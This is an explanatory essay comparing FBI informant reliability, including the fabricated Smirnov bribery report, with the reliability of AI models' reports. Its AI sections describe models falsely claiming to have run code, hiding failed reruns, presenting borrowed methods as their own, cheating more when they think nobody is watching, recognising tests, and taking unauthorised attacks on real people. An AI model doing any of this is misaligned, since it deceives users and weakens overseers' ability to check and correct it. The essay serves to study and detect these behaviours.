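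In 2018 the FBI extended a new review process to every field office. The offices chose which important informants headquarters would examine. Some officials suspected that the offices sent "softballs" and held back the troublesome ones, though the auditors did not test this. The field offices then decided whether to keep each informant and asked headquarters to agree. Of the 718 informants in the first 18 months, including a trial period, the offices dropped 39, and headquarters agreed to keep the other 679. If headquarters would have agreed to keep any informant, its agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is not evidence for or against the informant.

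The joint committee, by comparison, considered 414 files between February 2016 and November 2018. In about a third of these cases, it closed the file or attached questions, recommendations or other conditions. It closed one file because the informant was a child sex offender. The two groups of informants were different, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that reviewers outside the field office find reasons to object when they have real authority.

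### Which recommendations the FBI carried out

The auditors made 16 recommendations, and the FBI accepted all of them. It agreed to clear the backlog with enough trained staff, track long-term informants automatically, let reviewers record their conclusions, and have headquarters check the field offices' choices. Two, about the committee's membership and its own backlog, were also addressed to the Justice Department.

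All 16 recommendations appear to be closed. The Justice Department's *The Attorney General's Semiannual Management Report to Congress* (2025) lists audits more than a year old with unfinished work at the end of March 2025, and this audit is not among them. It is also missing from the 2026 report of the same title. The inspector general closes a recommendation only after full implementation, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Recommendations Issued by the Office of the Inspector General* (2022). But the semiannual lists are not perfectly consistent, because another FBI audit, from March 2019, is absent in 2025 and appears as unfinished in 2026.

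The first recommendation could be closed without every long-term informant getting the old five-year review, because it allowed the FBI either to follow the guidelines or to seek changes to them. The FBI had already begun discussing changes. Its inspectors had also recorded all the recommendations from their 2013 review of the informant programme as implemented, yet the 2019 auditors found some of the same problems.

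### Smirnov's record and his 2020 report

Alexander Smirnov became an informant in 2010 and passed the five-year mark in 2015, just as the FBI was discovering its backlog. It is not publicly known whether he ever had an enhanced review. According to his indictment, the FBI had used his information in various criminal investigations. PolitiFact reports that agents had repeatedly told him he must be truthful. Nobody has published how many of his reports proved true.

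In March 2017 Smirnov told his handling agent about contact with the owner of Burisma, a Ukrainian energy company. According to JURIST's *FBI informant indicted for false statement and obstructive crimes* (2024), he said the owner wanted to buy an American company and offer shares on an American stock exchange. He also mentioned that Hunter Biden, whose father Joe had been vice president until that January, was on Burisma's board, but he did not mention bribes.

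Three years later, Joe Biden was running for president, and Scott Brady, the US attorney in Pittsburgh, was reviewing allegations about Ukraine for Attorney General William Barr. His team found the 2017 report, and the FBI sent the handling agent back to Smirnov for more information. In June 2020 Smirnov said that Burisma executives had told him in 2015 or 2016 that they had paid Joe and Hunter Biden $5 million each. In return, he said, Hunter would use his father's influence to protect the company from a Ukrainian criminal investigation.

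The agent recorded this on an FD-1023, the form the FBI uses for what informants say, verified or not. The FBI's Pittsburgh office closed its assessment that August. Brady later testified that the report had seemed credible enough to pass to prosecutors in Delaware, who were already investigating Hunter Biden, and Barr said it had gone there for further investigation. Closing the assessment therefore did not mean that anyone had disproved the report.

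### "Highly credible"

The form became a political issue in 2023, when Republicans in Congress demanded it. After an FBI briefing in June, James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, described the unnamed source as a "trusted, highly credible informant" whom the bureau had used for more than ten years and paid a six-figure sum. Senator Charles Grassley's office says the FBI's deputy director, Paul Abbate, told senators that protecting the source was potentially "a question of life and death". Grassley released the form on 20 July, and Republicans cited it in arguing for Biden's impeachment.

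Comer described fairly accurately how the FBI had treated Smirnov, but none of that was evidence about bribes. The bureau would have had to protect an informant's identity whether or not this report was true. The payments showed that it had found him useful, presumably on other subjects.

Jamie Raskin, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the allegation was second-hand. The objection was valid even if Smirnov was honest, because Smirnov had told his handling agent that businessmen in the region often boasted and that he could not say whether the executives' claims were true. Even a perfect record as an informant would have been evidence only that the executives made the claims, not that they had paid anyone.

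### Travel records and emails

In July 2023, the FBI asked David Weiss, the chief federal prosecutor in Delaware, to help investigate the report. Smirnov's handling agent gave investigators his messages with Smirnov, some emails and travel records. Weiss, by then a special counsel, obtained an indictment in February 2024 that compares these records with Smirnov's story.

| What Smirnov said | What investigators found |
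|---|---|
| Burisma executives told him about the bribes in 2015 or 2016 | His emails with the company began in 2017, and travel records for him and an associate did not fit his account |
| The Bidens would protect Burisma from Ukraine's prosecutor general | By the time Smirnov was in contact with Burisma, Joe Biden had left office and the prosecutor general had been out of his job for about a year |
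| The Russians might have recorded Hunter Biden's calls at a hotel in Kyiv (a new claim in September 2023) | Hunter Biden had never been to Ukraine |

The messages also suggested a motive. In May 2020, a month before he first reported the alleged bribes, Smirnov sent his handling agent messages attacking Joe Biden. The indictment, quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), says he turned "routine and unextraordinary business contacts" into bribery allegations after expressing bias. NBC New York also reports that he disliked Biden.

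Smirnov's failure to mention the alleged bribes in 2017 was a warning sign that the FBI already had on file. Suppose that an informant who had heard about $10 million in bribes to a vice president and his son would mention them 80% of the time when discussing the company that paid them. Silence would then be five times as likely from an informant who had heard nothing. The agent who went back to Smirnov in 2020 could have asked what else he remembered from those years, and where he had been, before showing any interest in the Bidens.

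Most of this evidence existed in 2020. The Federalist's *Special Counsel Indictment Looks Just As Bad For David Weiss* (2024) complains that nobody in Weiss's office investigated the claims until Grassley released the form. The Federalist is partisan, but the dates in the indictment give this criticism some support. Brady's team had a better excuse for its limited checks because it could not use a grand jury to demand records.

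President Trump had first appointed Weiss as Delaware's federal prosecutor, and Weiss was prosecuting Hunter Biden on gun and tax charges when he charged Smirnov. It would therefore be hard to argue that he brought the Smirnov case as a favour to the Bidens.

### The guilty plea and the attempt to withdraw it

Officers arrested Smirnov at Las Vegas airport in February 2024, according to Axios' *FBI informant lied about Biden's Burisma ties, indictment says* (2024). The Justice Department's *Grand Jury Returns Indictment Charging FBI Confidential Human Source* lists two charges, making a false statement and creating a false record. In December 2024 Smirnov pleaded guilty to creating a false record and to tax evasion, and admitted that the bribery story was invented. In January 2025 a federal judge in Los Angeles sentenced him to six years in prison.

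The government changed its position after Trump returned to office. In April 2025 prosecutors joined Smirnov's lawyers in asking for his release during his appeal and said they would review their theory of the case. The judge refused to release him. By June 2026 Smirnov was trying to retract his confession with the Justice Department's support, according to IBTimes UK's *Disgraced FBI Informant Alexander Smirnov Admits Fabricating $10M Biden Bribery Hoax* (2026).

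Corn (2026), in *Why Is Trump's DOJ Still Helping the Russian-Linked Liar Who Smeared Biden?*, explains that Smirnov is appealing on a technical point. Smirnov says the judge broke a term of the plea deal about reducing his sentence for time already spent in custody, which the judge denies. The appeal court in Pasadena scheduled a hearing for 17 September 2026. If Smirnov wins, he could withdraw his plea, but the emails and travel records would still contradict his story. Those records are better evidence than his confession because people sometimes plead guilty to get a lighter sentence.

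There is strong evidence that Smirnov was a fabricator, but the evidence that Russia controlled him is weak. Corn, a journalist strongly critical of Trump, thinks the affair looked like a Russian operation. According to prosecutors, Smirnov said after his arrest that people linked to Russian intelligence had helped pass on a story about Hunter Biden. This may be true, but Smirnov had just been charged with lying. Even if it is true, it does not show that anyone in Russia gave him the bribery story in 2020. Corn points out that there has been no public inquiry into that question or into how the FBI handled Smirnov.

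### From one subject to another

The FBI had learned to trust Smirnov in criminal investigations, where agents could presumably check some of what he told them and he was paid for being useful. The 2020 report was about a politician he disliked, and it rested only on his word that certain conversations had taken place. His real contacts with Burisma made the story more believable but did not show that he had any access in 2015 or 2016. His record also could not show how he would behave on a subject where he had a grudge. This differs from the problem with Garbo, whose true reports could not rule out that he was under British control.

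Some of an informant's reliability carries over, since careful people tend to be careful about most things. To illustrate how much, suppose an agent sorts new informants into three types.

| Type of informant | Share of new informants | Reports on gangs that are true | Reports on politics that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful about everything | 40% | 90% | 90% |
| Careful only about gangs | 20% | 90% | 20% |
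| Careless about everything | 40% | 20% | 20% |

A new informant's report has a 62% chance of being true if it concerns gangs and a 48% chance if it concerns politics. If he then sends ten reports on gangs and all prove true, he is almost certainly not the careless type. The other two types are equally likely to produce that record, so the odds between them stay at 2 to 1. The chance that his next gang report is true rises to 90%, but the chance for a political report rises only to 67%.

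The agent should lower that figure again if the informant has a grudge and no known access. A careful informant without access would seldom have such a story to tell. If he would tell it 1% of the time, and an informant who is careful only about gangs would tell it 10% of the time, hearing the story changes the odds from 2 to 1 in favour of the careful type to 5 to 1 against. The chance that the story is true falls to about 32%, lower than for a political report from a stranger with no known grudge.

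An agent could avoid much of this error by recording an informant's reliability separately for each subject. When the informant starts reporting on a new subject, the agent would question him like a new volunteer, asking how he got the information and how he feels about the people involved. The letter grades that armies use to rate sources have the same weakness as the label "highly credible", because one letter covers everything a source reports.

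The informant's record would still be worth keeping after he was caught lying. In the example, a man who gives ten true reports on gangs and then invents a political story is almost certainly the second type, and his next report on gangs is still 90% likely to be true. Real informants don't fit these types so neatly, and one who has lied to hurt a politician might also lie to hurt a rival in a gang. The FBI would have good reason to recheck any of Smirnov's earlier reports that relied on his word alone, but much less reason to discard those that agents had confirmed with recordings, documents or other witnesses.

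## AI systems that report work they did not do

Investigators needed emails and travel records to disprove Alexander Smirnov's story. People who give work to AI agents have a similar problem on a smaller scale. An AI agent is a language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text, that can also run commands, edit files and carry out a long task by itself. When it finishes, it reports what it did. That report may be all the user knows about the work, and some reports describe work the agent never did.

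### Code that o3 could not have run

In April 2025 Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*. OpenAI had given the lab early access to o3, a model that writes out private reasoning before it answers. Transluce tested o3 without connecting it to any tools, so the model could write a program but could not run one. Even so, it often said that it had run one.

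In one conversation, a user asked o3 for a random prime number. o3 gave a very long number and said it had generated and tested it with a program. The number was not prime. When the user pointed this out, o3 said it had miscopied the number and had lost the original when it closed the program. In another conversation, o3 claimed to have done a calculation on a 2021 MacBook Pro.

After noticing such claims in their own conversations, the researchers had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet hold many more conversations with OpenAI's models and try to draw out false claims. The reasoning models made them more often than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did. The test worked like a known-answer question, because the models had no tools and so could not have run anything. The lack of tools may also have made o3 look worse than it would in ordinary use, since OpenAI had trained it to work with them.

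One of several causes Transluce suggested was that the system discarded o3's private reasoning after each reply. If a user then asked how o3 had found the number, o3 had no record to consult and could either admit this or make up a plausible account.

That cannot explain an example from Halstead and Westover, in which the false statement came in the same reply as the reasoning. They asked o3-mini, a smaller model, to factor 6,340,427 without skipping steps. The number is 1,861 × 3,407, but o3-mini did a few quick checks and decided it was prime. A summary of its reasoning shows that it noticed it had skipped steps, then decided to tell the user it had not. Halstead and Westover chose this example because it was so blatant, but o3-mini frequently claimed to have skipped nothing when given the same prompt, and it consistently failed to find any factors.

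It is usually harder to tell whether a model "meant" to deceive. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports that models in the AI Village, a project in which they work on open-ended tasks, have occasionally written in their reasoning that they intended to lie and then lied. More often, they make false statements so plainly self-serving that people would object to them from a human, whether or not they were intended. A user can't rely on the report in either case, but the cause matters to a developer, who would correct a confused model differently from one that conceals what it knows.

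### Research write-ups that left out the failures

Newer models are much more capable, and their misleading reports can be harder to spot. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI gave two models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours of computing each on specialised chips. Epoch asked them to invent a better way of training language models, then compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen.

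Sol achieved 35% of the human method's improvement on a generous reading. This fell to 15% after Epoch excluded gains outside the rules and adjusted for how much Sol's method slowed training. Fable 5's method produced no real improvement. Both models' write-ups implied that they had succeeded.

The models had inflated their scores by repeating almost identical training runs. Training involves some chance, so the same method scores a little differently each time. If a useless method's scores vary around the baseline with a standard deviation of one point, then on average a single run will show no gain, but the best of 20 runs will look about 1.9 points better. Both models wrote in their working notes that the repetition would falsely raise their scores, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model in training). In its write-up, Fable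 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing and for some of the measures, while Sol left them out.

The write-ups also described the methods in detail without making clear that the methods did little or came largely from existing work. Owen and Bye note that this made the write-ups misleading without being directly untrue. The paper mills of the 1950s similarly rewrote newspaper articles and hid where the information came from.

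Epoch also tested GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that had probably seen the human paper in training. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method, but did not mention that its method came from existing work. Epoch found this out because Astra had searched the project's files for the method's abbreviation.

An AI system can also overrate the originality of its work by honest mistake. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding, from tests with teams of scientists, that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, overestimates the novelty of minor variations on existing work. A test for lying will not catch an honest overestimate, which will still mislead the user.

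### How often a claim of finished work is false

Developers publish some figures on this in system cards, which describe their tests of a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, reports how often a model's final account of a training task contradicted what the model had done. On tasks that several models shared, the rate was 0.59% for Opus 4.6 and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1. The detection software flagged only clear-cut contradictions, so the true rates are probably higher.

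Rates of dishonest reporting are much higher when the work has failed or is unfinished. Digital Applied (2026), summarising an earlier Anthropic system card from June, describes a test that had models summarise a coding session where tests had failed and features were missing. Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, Fable 5 4.6% and Opus 4.8 3.7%. In Anthropic's count across all its training tasks, Fable 5's rate was only 0.20%. The two Fable 5 figures are compatible because a model that has finished its work has no failure to misreport.

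A user wants to know how likely the work is to be finished when the model says it is, which also depends on how difficult the task is. The table assumes that a model always reports a real success, and that it claims success whenever it summarizes a failure dishonestly.

| Model | False claims after a failure | Likelihood ratio of "finished" | If it completes 80% of such tasks | If it completes 10% of such tasks |
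|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 65.2% | 1.5 | 86% really finished | 15% really finished |
| Fable 5 | 4.6% | 22 | 99% really finished | 71% really finished |

Fable 5's claims are far more reliable than Sonnet 4.6's, but on very hard tasks nearly three in ten would still be false. Users tend to give better models harder work, so they may notice less improvement than the system cards suggest.

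### Why grading teaches models to guess

Language models start to invent facts in the first stage of training, when they learn to predict text. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) proves that a model that predicts text well must sometimes state false facts, even under ideal conditions. The problem is worst for facts that follow no pattern, such as a stranger's birthday. If such a fact appears only once in the training text, the model has little to distinguish it from plausible alternatives. The paper estimates that models will invent facts of this kind at a rate close to the share of them that appear exactly once.

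*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that later training often teaches the model to guess, when it could teach it to admit that it doesn't know, because of how developers grade answers. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" always scores zero. A model trained to score well will learn to guess, as a student does in an exam with no penalty for wrong answers.

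Results that OpenAI published alongside the paper illustrate this. Two of its models answered SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with known answers.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer | Usual score | Score if each wrong answer costs a point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 |

o4-mini scores slightly better on the usual measure, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues want developers to change the scoring of the main existing tests, since adding another test for made-up answers would leave the old incentives in place. Under their scheme, each question would include a confidence threshold for answering. If the threshold is 75%, a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses three, so a model that is exactly 75% sure would gain nothing on average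 by answering (0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0).

Partial credit for uncertainty does not necessarily solve the problem. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), WildBench, which grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale, gives some credit, but its guidelines suggest a lower mark for "I don't know" than for a fair answer with small invented details.

Pressing a human source for more than he can get may have a similar effect, because an agent paid by the report earns nothing by admitting that he has lost his access. But a human source usually starts out genuine and knows when he begins to invent. A model may learn to invent answers before anyone uses it, and may not be able to tell reliably which of its answers are guesses. Penalties for wrong answers help only if the model can tell when it is unsure.

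Rewarding answers also does not fully explain why a model would invent actions, as o3 did. The same incentive plausibly extends to invented actions. Graders who see only the final answer and a confident account of how the model got it may reward a convincing story about checking as much as real checking.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to reward a model's admissions separately from its answers. The model answers as normal, then writes a second statement saying whether it broke any instructions or took shortcuts. OpenAI grades that statement only on honesty, so admitting a fault does not lower the score for the main answer. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model both broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. This is an early result, and a model can only confess to a fault that it recognises.

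### What known-answer tests measure

SimpleQA is a large set of known-answer questions. With a test like this, an evaluator can ask a model thousands of questions in an afternoon and, unlike with a human source, there is no risk of causing offence. The results are good evidence of how often the model invents facts of that kind, but little evidence of whether it will report truthfully on its own work. Questions with published answers may also have appeared in the model's training text.

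Newer models are not always more willing to admit ignorance. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 declined fewer factual questions than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its overall score, which took the wrong answers into account, was slightly lower, though the difference was within the margin of error.

Published rates also depend on what the developer tested. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate (the share of answers with invented content) of 4.2%, then changed the figure less than an hour later. OpenAI said it had made corrections, and that most results vary by a few percentage points depending on the model version, the software around it and the run. That variation is large relative to 4.2%, so small differences between models on such tests mean little.

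### Asking the same thing in different ways

Known-answer questions work only when somebody knows the answer. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposes checking whether a model's answers contradict each other, which can reveal an error even when nobody knows the right answer. Suppose a model says that a bill has a 70% chance of becoming law and, in a separate conversation, a 45% chance of failing. The two probabilities should add up to 100%, so at least one is wrong.

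"Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks" tested forecasts by the language model GPT-4, legal judgements, and a chess program that plays better than any human, and found contradictions in all three. The chess program sometimes gave very different chances of winning for two positions that were equivalent under the rules, such as mirror images.

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka and other colleagues later scored contradictions between forecasts by treating each forecast as the price of a bet. If a forecaster gives a bill a 70% chance of passing and a 45% chance of failing, a trader could sell a bet on the first outcome for 70 cents and a bet on the second for 45 cents. If the winning bet pays a dollar, the trader collects $1.15 and pays out $1 whatever happens. The guaranteed profit of 15 cents measures the contradiction. Forecasters with smaller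 contradictions tended to be more accurate once the outcomes were known, so the score can help judge a forecaster before anyone can check its predictions.

Repeating a question detects fabrication better in models than in people. Psychologists found that it barely separates liars from truth-tellers, partly because liars memorise their stories. A model usually has no record of its last answer when it starts a new conversation, so an invented detail may change each time. When Kalai and colleagues asked one model for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

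If the model had given the same date three times, that would have been strong evidence that it wasn't guessing at random, but not that the date was right. A model that learned a wrong date from its training text will repeat it consistently. A forecaster that gives every event a 50% chance will also never contradict itself about whether a bill will pass or fail, but its forecasts will be useless.

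### What a model believes and what it says under pressure

A model that gives a wrong answer may be mistaken, or it may know the right answer and say something else. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) distinguishes these cases by comparing two answers from the model. Researchers first ask about a fact neutrally to find out what the model believes, then ask again in a situation that gives it a reason to say something false.

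For example, a company might use a model to answer customers, with hidden instructions (a system prompt) to say, falsely, that its batteries contain no cobalt. If the model says they contain cobalt when asked neutrally, but tells a customer they don't, the researchers count this as a lie. If it gives the false answer both times, it is honest but mistaken. Accuracy is therefore how well a model's beliefs match the facts, and honesty is how well its statements match its beliefs.

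The test has more than 1,500 examples. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six kinds, including requests for made-up statistics and situations where the model must admit an earlier falsehood or repeat it, as o3 did about its prime number. The main finding was that larger models were more accurate but not more honest. Most leading models did well on older truthfulness tests but lied substantially under pressure.

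A model that follows the battery company's instructions resembles a controlled agent more than a fabricator. It has the true information, but someone the customer cannot see decides what it passes on. The customer has no way of knowing that the model is playing a part, though some people might call this acting instead of lying.

Anthropic still uses MASK. In September 2026 it reported that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than its other recent models and more often followed system prompts to state falsehoods it judged fairly harmless. In the same assessment, Mythos 5.1 falsely claimed to have finished a task less often than earlier models. A single honesty score would hide this difference, much as the label "highly credible" hid how Smirnov's reliability varied by subject.

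MASK's weak point is that it infers what a model believes from the model's own answer in a neutral conversation. It can detect a model that changes its answer under pressure, but it would count a model that gave the same deliberately false answer in both conversations as mistaken rather than dishonest.

### Several models that agree

A user who doubts one model's answer can ask another, but the two answers are not independent. Developers train their models on much of the same public text, and some train on text that other models wrote. If a false claim is common in that text, several models may repeat it.

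In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On questions with four options, models that chose at random among the three wrong ones would agree a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when the models came from different companies.

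Suppose that two models are each right 80% of the time on questions with four options, and that they agree on an answer.

| How their errors are related | Both right | Both wrong with the same answer | Chance that the shared answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 64% | 1.3% | 98% |
| Both wrong on 12% of questions, with the same answer 60% of the time | 72% | 7.2% | 91% |

The second model still helps, but it removes only about half of the original 20% risk of error. It would have removed nine-tenths if the two models' errors were independent. A program that calculates the answer, or a document the models did not write, would usually be better corroboration than a third model.

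Shared errors also matter when one model grades another. Anthropic used Mythos 5 to judge Mythos 5.1's behaviour in about 4,100 test sessions because people could hardly have read them all. If the two models have the same blind spot, the judge may miss the faults the developer most needs to find.

### Comparing the report with the log

A case officer almost never has a full record of what his source did between meetings, but the developer of an AI agent often has one of what the agent did, because the software that runs it can record every command, file change and result. A reviewer can then check each claim in the final report against this record. If the agent reports that all 212 tests passed, for example, the log should show that it ran them, that they passed, and that it did not change the code afterwards.

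The log can also include the user's messages. While monitoring its staff's use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found rare cases in which the model got around a restriction, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. The user's instructions were on record, so reviewers could compare them with what the model claimed.

Most of the individual statements in the write-ups from Epoch's experiment were true, so checking each claim would have missed much of what was wrong. The reviewer also has to start from the log and check whether the report mentions everything important in it. This would reveal dozens of unreported reruns. It takes longer and needs more judgement, because any short report has to leave out most of what happened.

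A log is reliable only if the agent cannot alter it. It also records what the agent did without showing whether the work was good, and Epoch's researchers still had to work out how little the new methods contributed. Long tasks produce more records than people want to read, so developers have other models read much of them, and those models may share the agent's errors. Many users never see a log. They get the final report and sometimes the finished work, which they can test themselves.

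## Whether an AI system's test record holds when nobody checks

Before releasing an AI model, its developer wants to predict how it will behave in millions of conversations that nobody will read, and has to rely mainly on how it behaved in tests. The Germans had a similar record for the British double agent Garbo, whose checkable reports were mostly true. That record was a poor guide to his most important report, because the British could guess what the Germans would be able to check.

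A model could mislead its testers in this way only if it could tell a test from real use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. A model with this ability may still behave the same way in both situations, so researchers have to measure the ability and its effects separately.

### How well models recognise a test

In 2025, Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of whether AI models can tell a test from real use. They collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked nine leading models which kind each was. They scored the answers with the accuracy index used for polygraphs, on which guessing scores 0.5. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), which repeated the exercise with newer models, gives the highest score in the 2025 study as 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work.

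Li and colleagues used 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use. Each of 12 models read a transcript and answered up to five questions about it. Some questions were direct, such as whether the conversation was an evaluation. Others were indirect, such as whether the requester already seemed to know what a good response would look like, as an officer asking a known-answer question would. A transcript scored higher when more of a model's answers pointed to a test.

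The models' accuracy ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their predecessors. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, slightly above the polygraph's laboratory median of 0.86. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the same model recognised which test it was taking.

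Some of this apparent skill may come from differences in writing style. In one experiment, all six models judged real conversations with Claude models to be more like real use than real conversations with other companies' models. A researcher who mixes transcripts from different models may partly measure how well a model recognises who wrote a transcript. Li and colleagues developed a correction for this, but the range of 0.76 to 0.89 does not reflect this correction.

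The researchers treat their results as an upper limit, because a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. This assumes that the model answers honestly, which neither they nor earlier researchers had tested. A model that concealed its ability would score lower.

### Better behaviour when the test is obvious

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, published a study of training meant to stop models from acting covertly, for example by secretly breaking a rule. Covert actions fell sharply in their tests, but the models were often aware of being tested, so it was unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to real use. Anthropic had a similar difficulty with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Li and colleagues note that the rate at which this model mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training.

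An experimenter can study this by keeping a task the same and changing only whether the model is told the task is a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (November 2026) did this with a task that offered a tempting way to cheat. One version of the prompt began with an extra line saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave.

| Model | Runs with cheating, without the line | Runs with cheating, with the line |
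|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

An evaluator who used only the labelled version would have underestimated Fable 5.2's cheating on the unlabelled one by a factor of nearly five. The older model cheated more, but its behaviour on the labelled version predicted its behaviour on the unlabelled one much better.

The author calls these results very tentative because they come from a couple of days' work and a single task. The extra line may also have worked as an instruction, since telling a model that somebody is measuring its behaviour could imply that the person who wrote the task disapproves of cheating. A third version that forbade cheating without mentioning a test would help separate these explanations.

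Fable 5.2 had looked remarkably honest on most of peralice's other tasks. At first, peralice thought some of the cases marked as cheating were grading errors, because the model's descriptions of its solutions sounded innocent. peralice then looked more closely and found that the numbers in the descriptions differed from those in the code.

### Thousands of fresh starts

A model normally starts each session with no memory of earlier ones, so an evaluator can test it with the same question a thousand times without forewarning it.

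Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of Mythos 5.1 used about 2,100 written scenarios, some offering opportunities for serious misconduct and others imitating routine work. In each of about 4,100 sessions, another model acted as the investigator. It could invent users and tools, rewind the conversation and try something else, or start again. One session could contain dozens of conversations. To do the same with a human source, a case officer would have to erase the source's memory of each meeting before questioning him again.

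This many sessions can reveal rare faults, but only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. In the invented example below, a model behaves well in all 4,100 sessions. It always behaves well in tests it recognises and treats the other tests as real. The last column shows the highest rate of misconduct in similar real situations that is consistent with this record at 95% confidence.

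| Share of tests the model recognises | Sessions that provide evidence | Rate of misconduct that remains plausible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,100 | About 1 in 1,370 |
| 90% | 410 | About 1 in 137 |
| 99% | 41 | About 1 in 14 |
| All | 0 | Any rate |

The evaluator does not know which row applies. If the model recognises 99% of the tests, ten times as many sessions would bring the limit back to about 1 in 137. If it recognises all of them, more sessions will not help.

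The sessions also test the same model each time. Repeating the scenarios will not reveal a fault that appears only in a situation they omit, just as five agents controlled by one office in Havana could all leave out the same fact. Anthropic lists several situations that its testing covers poorly, including very long tasks, work alongside other AI agents and conversations in languages other than English. It also acknowledges that flaws in its simulated computers can reveal to the model that it is being tested.

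Evaluators can also compare versions by giving each the same scenarios. Anthropic considers its scores useful mainly for such comparisons, because the absolute figures depend on which scenarios it chose. On its overall measure of misconduct, Mythos 5.1 was slightly worse than Opus 5 and better than Mythos 5. But a newer version that recognises more of the scenarios as tests could score better without behaving better elsewhere.

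### A model that treated real people as simulated

A model can also behave worse because it believes it is being tested. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well Mythos 5 could break into a simulated computer network. The evaluators had deliberately given the model internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

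*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test in a simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of the exercise, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar problems in models from other companies, though Mythos 5 stood out.

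The model's stated belief that the situation was simulated therefore did little to excuse its behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. If a safe model would attack in 1% of such runs and an unsafe one in 20%, for instance, an attack would multiply the odds that the model is unsafe by 20, while a run without one would divide them by only about 1.2.

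Newer models attacked less often in a simulation, but Anthropic and AISI disagreed about whether this was due to better training or greater awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Either would lower the rate of attacks, so the lower rate could not show which explanation was right.

### Reading activity inside the model

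A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and transforms them in a series of steps, called layers, before it produces each word. Researchers can fit a simple formula, called a probe, that uses these numbers to predict something about the model's state. To build a probe for test awareness, they record the numbers while the model reads prompts from tests and from real use, then find the combination of numbers that best separates the two groups.

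*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes such probes in six models that outside researchers can inspect internally. The probe's accuracy index was above 0.7 at the best layer in each model. This shows that the models represent the difference internally, but not that they act on it.

To find out whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, researchers can strengthen or suppress the internal pattern it associates with tests, which nobody could do with a human source. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which this changed a model's behaviour on safety tests. The experiment is more direct than adding a line to the prompt, because the researcher doesn't have to tell the model anything.

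Anthropic also uses readings of a model's internal activity to judge whether awareness of being tested affects what the model does in audits. An investigator with tools for taking these readings reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect awareness of a test with a particular choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

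The article's main complaint is that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behaviour. This is a serious omission, because the 43% could include cases where the model behaved better because it thought it was being watched, behaved worse because it thought nobody could get hurt, or only mentioned that the scenario looked artificial. A developer would need to respond differently to each.

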